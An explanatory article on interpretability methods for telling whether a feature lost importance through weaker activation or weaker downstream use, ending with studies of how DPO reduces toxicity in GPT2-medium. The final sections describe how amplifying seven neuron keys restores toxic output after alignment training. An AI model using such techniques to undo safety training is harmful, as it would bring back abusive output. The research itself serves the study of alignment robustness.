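# Why a neural network feature loses importance: weaker activation or weaker downstream use

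## Features, activations and sensitivity

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the intermediate results between layers are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often find that a property such as "this text is toxic" corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and that the property is more strongly present the further the network's internal state lies along that direction. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and they judge its importance by how much the output depends on it.

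That importance can change. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model that sometimes writes abuse, training it further on examples of better behavior, and then finds that the toxicity direction contributes less to the output than before. This could be because the earlier layers activate the feature less, or because the later layers respond less to a signal that is as strong as before. The difference matters in practice because if the later layers still respond to the signal, anything that reactivates it can bring the abuse back. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a case of this sort in GPT2-medium, a small language model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

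### Layers, directions and latents

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input, computes an output, and adds that output to the vector. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT2-medium has 24 layers, and its vector has 1,024 entries.

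Upstream layers come before the depth at which a feature is read, and downstream layers come after it. A feature direction is a vector d of the same length as the residual stream, and the feature's activation is how far the current state h extends along d, usually the dot product h · d. One way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier, or probe, on the internal states. Lee and colleagues did this with a large set of comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. A probe shows only that the information can be read from the states, and later layers may not use it.

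A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) writes the state as a constant, plus each dictionary direction multiplied by its activation, plus an error term for whatever the dictionary misses. The dictionary entries are called latents. Their activations are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses a dictionary of two million latents.

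### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation measures how the output changes when a feature is removed. The experimenter sets the feature's activation to zero or to its average over a large body of text. The average is often the better replacement for a feature that is never fully off, because zero would be an unusual value for it.

Steering adds some amount of the feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which replaces the state h with h + αd, where d is the latent's direction and α is a number the experimenter picks. Steering therefore shows what the downstream layers would do with the feature if it were present, but it isn't evidence that the model produces the feature unprompted.

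Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value recorded in a different run. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". They score the model by how much more probable it makes "are" than "is". If copying one internal value from the plural run into the singular run raises the score, that value carries information about grammatical number. The second run can also come from a different version of the model, which makes patching useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned successor.

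### Attribution as an estimate of ablation

Testing features this way takes a separate run of the network for each feature. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. So researchers estimate the effect instead.

Write f(a) for the output score on a given input as a function of the feature's activation a, keeping everything else in the incoming state fixed. Let b be the baseline, the value that ablation would put in place of a. The feature's contribution is the drop in score under ablation, f(a) − f(b). If f is roughly a straight line between the two values, then

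f(b) ≈ f(a) + (b − a) × f′(a)

where f′(a) is the slope of the score at the observed activation. Rearranging gives

f(a) − f(b) ≈ (a − b) × f′(a)

The right-hand side is the attribution, which is the activation relative to the baseline multiplied by the gradient f′(a). The gradient is the feature's sensitivity, the change in output per unit of activation on this input. A single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes the gradients for all the features at a given layer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing derive the same formula with the average activation as baseline. Their formula has a minus sign because they score the model by its loss on a given answer, and a lower loss means a more probable answer.

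Attribution is defined relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a sensitivity of 0.2, its attribution against a baseline of zero is 0.6, which estimates what the feature adds compared with its absence. Against an average activation of 2.5, the attribution is 0.1, which estimates what the feature adds compared with its usual level. A study that compares two models needs to fix the baseline beforehand, because recomputing the average after fine-tuning can change the attribution on a given input even when the activation and sensitivity there stay the same.

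It also helps to distinguish activation and sensitivity from their product. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation, a "directional sensitivity" (the gradient's component along the latent's direction), and a score that multiplies the two. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient picks out the latents that could cause a given answer most strongly, while attribution picks out those that did, because it also requires the latent to be active. Usage varies, however. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks latents by their average gradient alone and calls this "attribution".

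In practice, strong activation is a poor guide to strong effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and, separately, on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Latents rarely scored high on both. Discarding those with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold.

### When the estimate fails

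Attribution extends a straight line from a single point, so it goes wrong wherever the response curves between the activation and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of saturation, where the response has flattened out. The true change in output is about 0.993, but the slope at the end point is only about 0.034. Because the input is a distance of 1 from the baseline, the attribution is also about 0.034, and a feature responsible for nearly the whole output looks irrelevant.

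The estimate can also be too large, when the slope at the observed point is steeper than the average slope between that point and the baseline. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for connections inside a model and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects overall. The largest outliers came from curved responses of this kind.

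In transformers, saturation often comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution missed many important components because the attention weights involved were on a flat part of their curve. They also describe a failure that occurs when a feature's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the estimated total far too small.

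Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most SAE latents but too low in the earliest layers. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the activation and the baseline. This takes more computation, and the result still depends on the baseline and the path.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching arises downstream of the component under study. To leading order, the error is half the curvature of the response times the squared distance between activation and replacement. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). This complicates comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because changes to the later layers may alter both the accuracy of the estimate and the quantity it estimates.

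### What can change between two measurements

The input texts, the upstream weights and the downstream weights can all differ between a measurement on the base model and one on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning usually changes both sets of weights. The texts also differ if the researcher measures each model on its own answers.

On a fixed text, a feature's activation depends on the upstream weights but not the downstream ones, because computation within a pass runs only forward. The upstream weights also affect the rest of the residual stream, including other features that later layers combine with this one.

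The phrase "input distribution" is ambiguous here. It can mean the texts given to the model or the activations that reach the later layers. Lee and colleagues gave GPT2-medium the same 1,199 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and found that the residual stream reaching the later layers had shifted. The input distribution therefore changed only in the second sense. Using the terms "input texts" and "incoming activations" avoids the ambiguity.

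### Sensitivity is not the same as downstream weights

A fall in sensitivity does not prove that fine-tuning rewired the later layers. Sensitivity is the slope of the downstream response at a particular activation, so it can also change because the activation has changed. For example, suppose the downstream response is sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−a), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Kramár and colleagues note that attention follows exactly this curve when only one of the tokens competing for it varies. The figures below are calculated from this formula, with a baseline of zero.

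| Activation a | Response | Sensitivity | Attribution | True effect of setting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.482 |

Between a = 0 and a = 4, the sensitivity falls by 93% even though no weight has changed. In the last two columns, attribution drops by two thirds as the activation goes from 2 to 4, while the feature's true contribution grows. A researcher who looked only at attribution would wrongly conclude that the feature had lost importance.

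Sensitivity to a feature can fall even if the feature's own activation stays the same. If a second feature c feeds the same curve, the response is sigmoid(a + c). With a held at 0, raising c from 0 to 4 cuts the sensitivity to a from 0.25 to 0.018. If fine-tuning changed only the upstream weights and this raised c, the toxicity feature's activation could stay the same while sensitivity to it fell sharply. The same pattern would appear if the later layers had been retrained to ignore toxicity. To tell the cases apart, one has to give the old and new downstream layers the same incoming activations.

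Real networks show a similar dependence on context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE latents from the language model Gemma-2-2B, each in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed while the weights stayed frozen. Removing a latent always shifts the internal state along the same line, so if the later layers responded in a fixed way, the scores would also move in a fixed direction. By the team's criteria, they rarely did. Among latents tied to facts about cities and countries, and active in enough contexts to judge, the effects shared a single direction for 5 of 7,715 latents in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Many of the others fitted none of the patterns the team tested for, so the counts show that a constant response is rare, but not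 what form the variation takes. The experiment also removed whole latents, which is a larger change than a gradient describes.

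## How to split a fall in importance into its parts

Attribution is the product of activation and sensitivity, so ordinary algebra can split a change in it. Write a for a feature's activation, measured from a fixed baseline, and g for its sensitivity. The subscript 0 marks values in the base model, the subscript 1 marks values in the fine-tuned model on the same text, and Δ stands for the new value minus the old one. Then

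Δ(a × g) = Δa × g₀ + a₀ × Δg + Δa × Δg

The term Δa × g₀ is how much the attribution would have changed if only the activation had changed, and a₀ × Δg is how much it would have changed if only the sensitivity had. The interaction term, Is Δa × Δg, is nonzero only when both changed. The three terms add up exactly to the change in attribution, however large the changes are, but attribution only estimates the effect of ablating the feature.

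Suppose fine-tuning cuts a feature's activation from 4 to 1 and its sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.2. Its attribution falls from 2.0 to 0.2, a change of −1.8. The fall in activation alone would have changed attribution by −1.5, and the fall in sensitivity alone would have changed it by −1.2. Those add up to −2.7, and the interaction of +0.9 brings the total to −1.8. The interaction is positive because each change leaves less attribution for the other to remove. Cutting the sensitivity by 0.3 lowers attribution by 1.2 when the activation is 4, but by only 0.3 when the activation is 1.

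Social scientists have used this split for decades. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 asked how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from their different age structures and how much from different death rates at each age. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of her paper, published regression versions that split wage gaps into a part due to differences in workers' characteristics and a part due to differences in the coefficients that link those characteristics to pay. Activation corresponds to the age structure or the workers' characteristics, and sensitivity corresponds to the death rates at each age or the coefficients.

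In the wage studies, Oaxaca interpreted the coefficient part as the effect of discrimination, which does not follow from the algebra alone. Labeling the sensitivity part "rewiring of the later layers" also goes beyond the algebra, and it can be wrong because sensitivity depends on the incoming activations too.

### Why the order matters

A researcher who wants two parts that add up to the total has to include the interaction in one or both of them. One way is to treat the changes as happening one after the other. The effect of the second change is then calculated with the first already made, so it includes the interaction.

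| Method | Activation part | Sensitivity part | Activation's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation changes first (old sensitivity) | −1.50 | −0.30 | 83% |
| Sensitivity changes first (new sensitivity) | −0.60 | −1.20 | 33% |
| Midpoint (average of old and new values) | −1.05 | −0.75 | 58% |

The same measurements therefore support both "mostly weaker activation" and "mostly weaker downstream use". Attribution is 2.0 with both old values, 0.5 with the new activation and old sensitivity, 0.8 with the old activation and new sensitivity, and 0.2 with both new values. These four numbers describe the situation completely, and both orders fit them perfectly, so more data or more precise measurements would not help choose between them. The orders differ only in the accounting rule that assigns the interaction of 0.9 to one part or the other.

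The choice can depend on what the researcher wants to know. One question is how much attribution would have fallen if fine-tuning had changed only the activation, and the answer is 1.5. Another is how much attribution would return if something reactivated the feature in the fine-tuned model. The answer is 0.6, a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer worried about the return of abusive output probably wants the second number, since users will be running the model with the new downstream layers.

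Where no order seems natural, the usual compromise is to average over all of them. For each order, the analyst records how much the result changes when each factor switches from old to new, then averages each factor's changes across the orders. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, describe the same difficulty in economics. When inputs combine non-linearly, the parts often depend on the order in which the analyst zeroes out the inputs, and they need not add up to the whole. They recommend a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, had already built a general framework on that rule.

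With two factors, this gives the midpoint split, which Kitagawa had also used. *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* separates a factor's share into the factor's own marginal contribution and a weighted sum of its interactions with other factors. In the example, the activation part is −1.5 plus half of the 0.9 interaction, or −1.05.

Averaging assumes that every order deserves equal weight, so it assigns half of the interaction to each factor. This split is formally fair, but it isn't a finding about the network. The 58% figure uses a sensitivity of 0.35, which neither model has. It seems safer to report the results for both orders, with the midpoint as a summary.

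Percentages are also harder to read when the parts have opposite signs. Suppose the activation had risen from 4 to 5 while the sensitivity fell from 0.5 to 0.2. Attribution would fall by 1.0, and the midpoint split would give an activation part of +0.35 and a sensitivity part of −1.35. These are −35% and 135% of the fall, which is correct but more confusing than the raw amounts.

### Why separate averages mislead

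Researchers usually measure a feature over a large set of texts and report averages. Comparing its average activation and average sensitivity before and after can miss the fall in importance entirely, as an invented example with two texts shows.

| Model | Activations | Sensitivities | Mean activation | Mean sensitivity | Mean attribution | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | +2 |
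| Fine-tuned model A | 8, 0 | 0, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Fine-tuned model B | 0, 8 | 1, 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |

In the base model, the later layers respond to the feature on the text where it is active. In both fine-tuned models they respond only where it is absent, so it contributes nothing. Yet the mean activation and the mean sensitivity are the same in all three models. The missing quantity is the covariance, which measures whether activation and sensitivity tend to be high on the same texts:

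mean(a × g) = mean(a) × mean(g) + cov(a, g)

The product of the means is 2 in every row. The covariance adds 2 in the base model and subtracts 2 in the others.

A change in covariance can come from activation or sensitivity, and the covariance alone isn't enough to tell which. Models A and B have identical summary figures, even though only the sensitivities changed in A and only the activations changed in B. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to split the change in attribution on each text into an activation part and a sensitivity part, then average each part across the texts. On the first text, attribution falls from 8 to 0 in both models. The whole fall comes from sensitivity in A, where activation stays at 8, and from activation in B, where sensitivity stays at 1. The second text contributes nothing in either model.

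This remedy requires running both models on the same texts and matching them token by token. If each model is run on its own answers, the tokens can't be paired, and the change in covariance has to remain a separate term, attributed to neither activation nor downstream use.

### Three factors and eight combinations

When the texts differ as well as the weights, the fall in importance can be split among three factors: the texts, the upstream weights and the downstream weights. Each can be old or new, which gives eight combinations.

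Four of them use the upstream layers of one model with the downstream layers of the other. To build such a hybrid, the researcher uses activation patching to replace the second model's entire residual stream at the chosen depth with the first model's, for every token. The second model's later layers then run on the patched states, and a backward pass through those layers gives the sensitivity.

Suppose the activation in the example fell from 4 to 1 because the new texts halved it and the new upstream weights halved it again. Suppose also that sensitivity depends only on the downstream weights.

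| Texts | Upstream weights | Downstream weights | Mean attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 2.0 |
| new | old | old | 1.0 |
| old | new | old | 1.0 |
| old | old | new | 0.8 |
| new | new | old | 0.5 |
| new | old | new | 0.4 |
| old | new | new | 0.4 |
| new | new | new | 0.2 |

Three factors can change in six orders. Averaging over all six gives −0.55 for the texts, −0.55 for the upstream weights and −0.70 for the downstream weights. With two factors, the midpoint split gave −0.75 for the downstream weights. Their part shrank only because the analyst divided the other factor into two.

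The Owen variant of the Shapley value deals with this by grouping related factors and averaging only over orders that keep each group together. If texts and upstream weights form a group, they get −0.525 each and the downstream weights get −0.75 again. Researchers should also choose the grouping before they see the results.

Hybrids also show whether a change in importance came from the upstream or downstream weights, which the split into activation and sensitivity cannot. With the same sigmoid response as before, suppose new upstream weights raise the activation from 2 to 4 while the downstream weights stay the same. Attribution falls from 0.21 to 0.07. The midpoint split gives an activation part of +0.12 and a sensitivity part of −0.26, which looks like a loss of downstream use. In the hybrid runs, exchanging the downstream layers makes no difference because the two sets are identical,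 so the upstream weights account for the full change of −0.14.

The averaging works for any score, so a researcher can fill the eight cells with measured ablation effects and avoid the errors of the gradient estimate. Measuring ablations is slower, but it would correct the conclusion in the sigmoid case, where the feature's true contribution grew.

All of this assumes that the two models use the same coordinates at the point where they are joined. The base model might write and read toxicity along one direction while the fine-tuned model writes and reads it along another, with both using the feature equally well. Every measurement would then wrongly indicate a loss. A researcher who looks for the old direction in the new model would find neither activation nor sensitivity, and the hybrids would fail because one half writes toxicity along a direction that the other half does not read.

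Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so large shifts of this kind are possible but less likely than between two models trained separately. One can check for them by building hybrids on texts where both models give the same answers and seeing whether the hybrids give those answers too. Even then, the later layers receive states they did not encounter in training, so a strange result from a hybrid may reflect this mismatch.

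*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) gives a shared measurement space, such as paired prompts or fixed probes, as the first requirement for explaining how a model changed. It also calls for placebo controls, which here could mean fine-tuning the base model on unrelated data and repeating the split. If the same fall appears, it is probably due to general drift rather than the training under study.

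### Measuring how strongly later layers use a feature

The gradient is the cheapest measure of downstream use, but it describes only very small changes around the current state. A more direct test is to inject an equal dose. The researcher adds the same amount α of the feature direction d to both models and compares the responses:

response = f(h + αd) − f(h)

Here h is the incoming state and f is the score that the later layers compute from it. If the response is linear, the test agrees with the gradient. In the running example, a dose of 3 raises the score by 1.5 in the base model and by 0.6 in the fine-tuned one.

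The gradient and the response to a dose can disagree when the response is nonlinear. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the later layers ignore the feature until its activation exceeds 3, and their response then equals the excess. At an activation of 1, the gradient is zero and a dose of 1 has no effect. A dose of 5 raises the activation to 6 and produces a response of 3. Someone who looked only at the gradient would wrongly conclude that the later layers no longer use the feature, when fine-tuning has only raised the threshold.

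The test therefore needs several changes to the activation, both increases and decreases, that keep it within the range that occurs on real texts. With the sigmoid response at an activation of 4, adding 2 raises the score by only 0.016, while subtracting 4 lowers it by 0.482.

The choice of h also matters, because the upstream weights can still influence the result unless both sets of later layers receive the dose in the same recorded states. Many transformers also rescale the state by its overall size before each layer processes it, so the same dose has less effect in a larger state. If fine-tuning has changed the typical size of the states, it helps to report the dose relative to that size as well.

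A third approach is to read connection strengths from the weights. It uses transcoders, which are dictionaries like SAEs except that they imitate a layer's computation, so each latent has a direction that it reads and one or more directions that it writes. The direct connection from a source latent s to a target latent t, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of what s writes with what t reads:

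V = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t reads) · (the vector that t reads)

A virtual weight is the same on every text, which seems ideal for separating downstream weights from activations. *Circuit Insights* builds on this property of transcoders with WeightLens, a method that interprets latents from their weights without a dataset. WeightLens matches or beats existing methods on latents whose meaning does not depend on context.

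The trouble is that a large virtual weight may never matter. Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap, and many pairs have sizable connections by accident. If the two latents are never active together, the connection does nothing. Two corrections bring in data on co-activation. Writing E for the average over tokens, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

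ERA = V × E[a_s, counted only where a_t > 0]

and the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) tested how far raw weights can mislead by expanding a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. For the token "IN", the largest connection to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection affects the output about a thousandth as much as the token's most effective connections. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of log-probability). For a latent that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest connections were also useful.

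The study estimated how much the output probabilities would change if each connection were removed. It used a second-order estimate, which copes better with saturated gradients. It treated ERA and TWERA as proxies for this quantity and found them quite similar to it. The evidence comes from a very small model with no rescaling between layers, so the agreement may be weaker in large models. ERA and TWERA also cover only direct connections through the residual stream, not those that pass through attention, and TWERA works poorly for latents that suppress each other.

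Both corrections have another drawback when comparing two models, because they put activation back into a measure that was supposed to exclude it. If V stays at 0.5 while the co-activation average falls from 4 to 1, ERA drops from 2.0 to 0.5 even though no connection has weakened. To compare only the weights, a researcher can compute the co-activation average once, on the base model, and combine it with the virtual weights of both models. This requires latents that match across the two models, which is the problem of shared coordinates again.

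### Predicting attribution after fine-tuning

The splits so far compare two finished models. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict attributions in the fine-tuned model before fine-tuning. They want to help developers who identify the parts of a model that matter for a task and then train only those parts, or train them more heavily. The parts that matter in the base model may differ from those that matter after it has learned the task.

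Their attribution compares the activation on a normal input with the activation on an altered input, which serves as the baseline. Call the difference X and the gradient Y, and let θ stand for all the model's parameters. For a small training step Δθ, they derive

Δ(X × Y) ≈ Δθ · [ (∂X/∂θ) × Y + X × (∂Y/∂θ) ]

This is the product rule from calculus. The first term covers the change in activation, and the second covers the change in sensitivity. The interaction is negligible for a tiny step because it is proportional to the square of the step.

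Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the exact prediction would need the sum of these changes along the whole training run. Chen and colleagues replace the sum with an extrapolation:

1. They fine-tune the model very lightly, for one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the usual learning rate. The resulting change in the parameters gives a direction, Δθ.
2. They multiply that direction by a number K, to stand for the full distance that training will cover.
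3. They evaluate the bracketed expression at the start and at the extrapolated end, take the average, and multiply it by K × Δθ.
4. They repeat this for ten random values of K and average the results.

To avoid computing second derivatives, they estimate the change in the gradient by subtracting the base model's gradient from the lightly tuned model's.

The team tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. On four small language tasks, they compared the method's 50 highest-ranked components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. The two lists overlapped by 28% to 36%, compared with 18% to 24% for rankings taken from the base model or the lightly tuned one. The method did consistently better than those rankings but still missed roughly two thirds of the components that mattered most in the fully fine-tuned model.

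The practical results were stronger. When the team updated only the top 20% of individual parameters, accuracy on arithmetic questions was 98.8% with the predicted ranking, 87.2% with the lightly tuned model's ranking, 55.8% with the base model's ranking and 43.8% with a random choice. On true-or-false logic questions, the base model's ranking did slightly worse than random (87.5% against 88.3%), which supports the claim that importance before training is a poor guide to importance afterwards. When the team instead adjusted how much training whole components received, the predicted ranking barely beat the lightly tuned model's on arithmetic (100% against 99.6%).

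The extrapolation assumes that training continues in a straight line in the direction of the first small step. It also assumes that the bracketed expression changes fairly evenly along the way, since it uses only the expression's values at the two ends. Even for the top-ranked components, the predicted change is at least ten times the starting attribution, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the extrapolation. The team found suitable ranges for K by comparing predictions with the fully fine-tuned model, which a developer would not yet have. They propose using a small predictor to choose K instead, but they trained that predictor on overlap with the fully fine-tuned model too. All the tasks have single-token answers.

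### A split along the training path

Chen and colleagues add their two terms together and use the sum to rank components. Kept apart, the terms give another way to split a change in attribution. The derivation here goes beyond their paper. At each moment of training, multiply the current sensitivity by the small change in activation, and the current activation by the small change in sensitivity. Adding these up over the whole run gives

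activation part = ∫ g da

sensitivity part = ∫ a dg

The two parts add up to the total change, with no interaction term. You can also split each part by parameter, because the effect of a small step is the sum of the effects of its individual parameter changes. On a fixed text, downstream weights cannot affect the activation, so three contributions remain: upstream weights acting through activation, upstream weights acting through sensitivity, and downstream weights acting through sensitivity. This separates downstream retraining from saturation caused by upstream changes, without hybrids.

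The result depends on the path, however. In the running example, the activation part is −1.5 if activation falls before sensitivity, −0.6 if sensitivity falls first, and −1.05 if the two change together along a straight line, as the earlier table shows. Other paths can give results outside that range. Suppose activation first rises from 4 to 6, sensitivity then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and activation finally drops from 6 to 1. The activation part is 2 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 = 0, so sensitivity accounts for the entire fall even though activation ended up 75% lower. If activation is plotted against sensitivity, the activation parts for two paths differ by the area enclosed between the paths. For the two sequential paths, this area is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, the size of the interaction.

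A developer who saved checkpoints during training can approximate the integral by applying the midpoint split between each checkpoint and the next, then adding up the parts. In the example above, using only the first and last checkpoints attributes 58% of the fall to activation. Adding a checkpoint at each point where the run changes direction reduces that share to 0%, because the intermediate checkpoints can show the order in which activation and downstream use changed. The split depends on the path training took, so two runs that finish with exactly the same weights can have different splits.

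## Toxicity in language models after preference training

Two studies used the same training method and test prompts to examine how fine-tuning makes a language model less abusive. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model keeps its toxic components but activates them less. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that those components explain only a small part of the effect. Lee is also an author of the second paper, which partly revises his own claim. Both accounts concern activation and leave open whether the later layers also respond less.

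### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Write π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref for the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

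where β is a constant, set to 0.1 in both studies. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

This formula doesn't determine which part of the network should change. For a single next token, the difference in log-probability between two candidates is h · (e⁺ − e⁻), where h is the final hidden state and e⁺ and e⁻ are the output layer's vectors for the two tokens. Training could widen this difference by moving h or by changing the token vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding a fixed direction to h, which attributes the whole change to the activation. That approximation holds only locally, and it applies at the last hidden state, where almost nothing is downstream except the output layer.

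### Key vectors and value vectors

Each transformer layer contains an attention mechanism and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both studies concentrate on the MLPs. The output of an MLP is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream that enters the MLP, kᵢ is a key vector and vᵢ is a value vector. Each key-value pair is a neuron. GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or about 98,000 in total. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values at or slightly below zero.

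A neuron writes its value vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation mᵢ that depends on the key vector and the incoming state. The dot product of the value vector with a token's embedding shows whether the neuron makes that token more or less likely, and is the same for every input. A value vector that promotes insults is therefore a feature direction in the sense used so far, with mᵢ as its activation.

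### Toxicity bypassed, not removed

Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the MLPs for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One in layer 19 promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

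To check that these vectors affect toxicity, the researchers subtracted them from the last layer's state while the model continued 1,199 prompts designed to provoke extremely toxic text. An automated classifier gave the continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453 for the unmodified model, 0.305 with a scaled copy of the layer-19 vector subtracted, and 0.245 with the probe direction subtracted.

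For DPO, the team built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT2-medium's ordinary output. They generated the toxic one with PPLM, a technique that pushes the model's activations toward an attribute as it generates text, and used the toxicity probe to define that attribute. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

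Preference training barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. This was also true of the toxic neurons' keys and values. The neurons' activations still fell, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted to a region where their keys respond less.

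Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in the value vectors of many earlier neurons. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and GELU gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations. Multiplying by a negative activation reverses the direction of the change. For example, if a value vector moves by −0.01 along some direction and its activation is −0.1, the neuron's output moves by +0.001. A thousand such neurons would together move the state by one unit.

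This is the simplest form of the upstream account. The toxic value vectors are still there, but training has changed earlier layers so that the state activates them less. Lee and colleagues describe the capability as "bypassed" rather than removed.

### Bringing the toxicity back

If that account is right, reactivating the toxic neurons should undo the training. Lee and colleagues selected the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by 10 in the fine-tuned model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed at 23.3.

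Amplifying these neurons' output restored the toxicity, which is evidence that later layers still respond to it. But the experiment doesn't show that they respond as strongly as they did before training, because the amplified output may have been far larger than it ever was in the base model.

Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as enlarging the region of states that activate the neurons. In the formula above, which leaves out bias terms, multiplying a key by 10 cannot change the sign of k · x, so it mainly amplifies neurons that are still active. If DPO lowered k · x from 2 to 0.5, for example, the activation would fall from 1.95 to 0.35. Scaling the key by 10 would then raise the activation to 5, well above its original value.

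Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of their study. They argue that a tenfold increase resembles adding a steering vector, and that producing a behavior this way does not prove that the same neurons caused it to disappear. They also repeated the experiment with smaller factors.

| Factor applied to the seven key vectors | Toxicity | Perplexity |
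|---|---|---|
| None (model after DPO) | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 21.72 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 23.36 |
| 10 | 0.458 | 37.33 |

Doubling the keys raised toxicity above its original level, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of extreme scaling. Whether doubling pushes the activations past their original values depends on how far DPO had lowered them. At a factor of 10, the original study and the replication both measured a toxicity of 0.458, but they disagree on perplexity. In the replication, Yang and colleagues found that it had risen to 37.33, a sign that the intervention had damaged the model's language.

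Doubling the same seven keys in the base model would help interpret the fine-tuned model's result. If toxicity rose much more in the base model, DPO would have weakened the downstream response without eliminating it.

### A few neurons or many

The reactivation experiment tests whether a few toxic neurons can restore toxicity, but not whether DPO removed it by damping those neurons. Yang and colleagues tested the latter in GPT2-medium and three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of Wikipedia-based pairs. They then used activation patching in the opposite direction to the reactivation experiment, keeping the base model and setting chosen neurons to their post-DPO activations.

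DPO does not appear to work mainly by damping the most toxic neurons. Patching the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe produced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity that DPO achieved.

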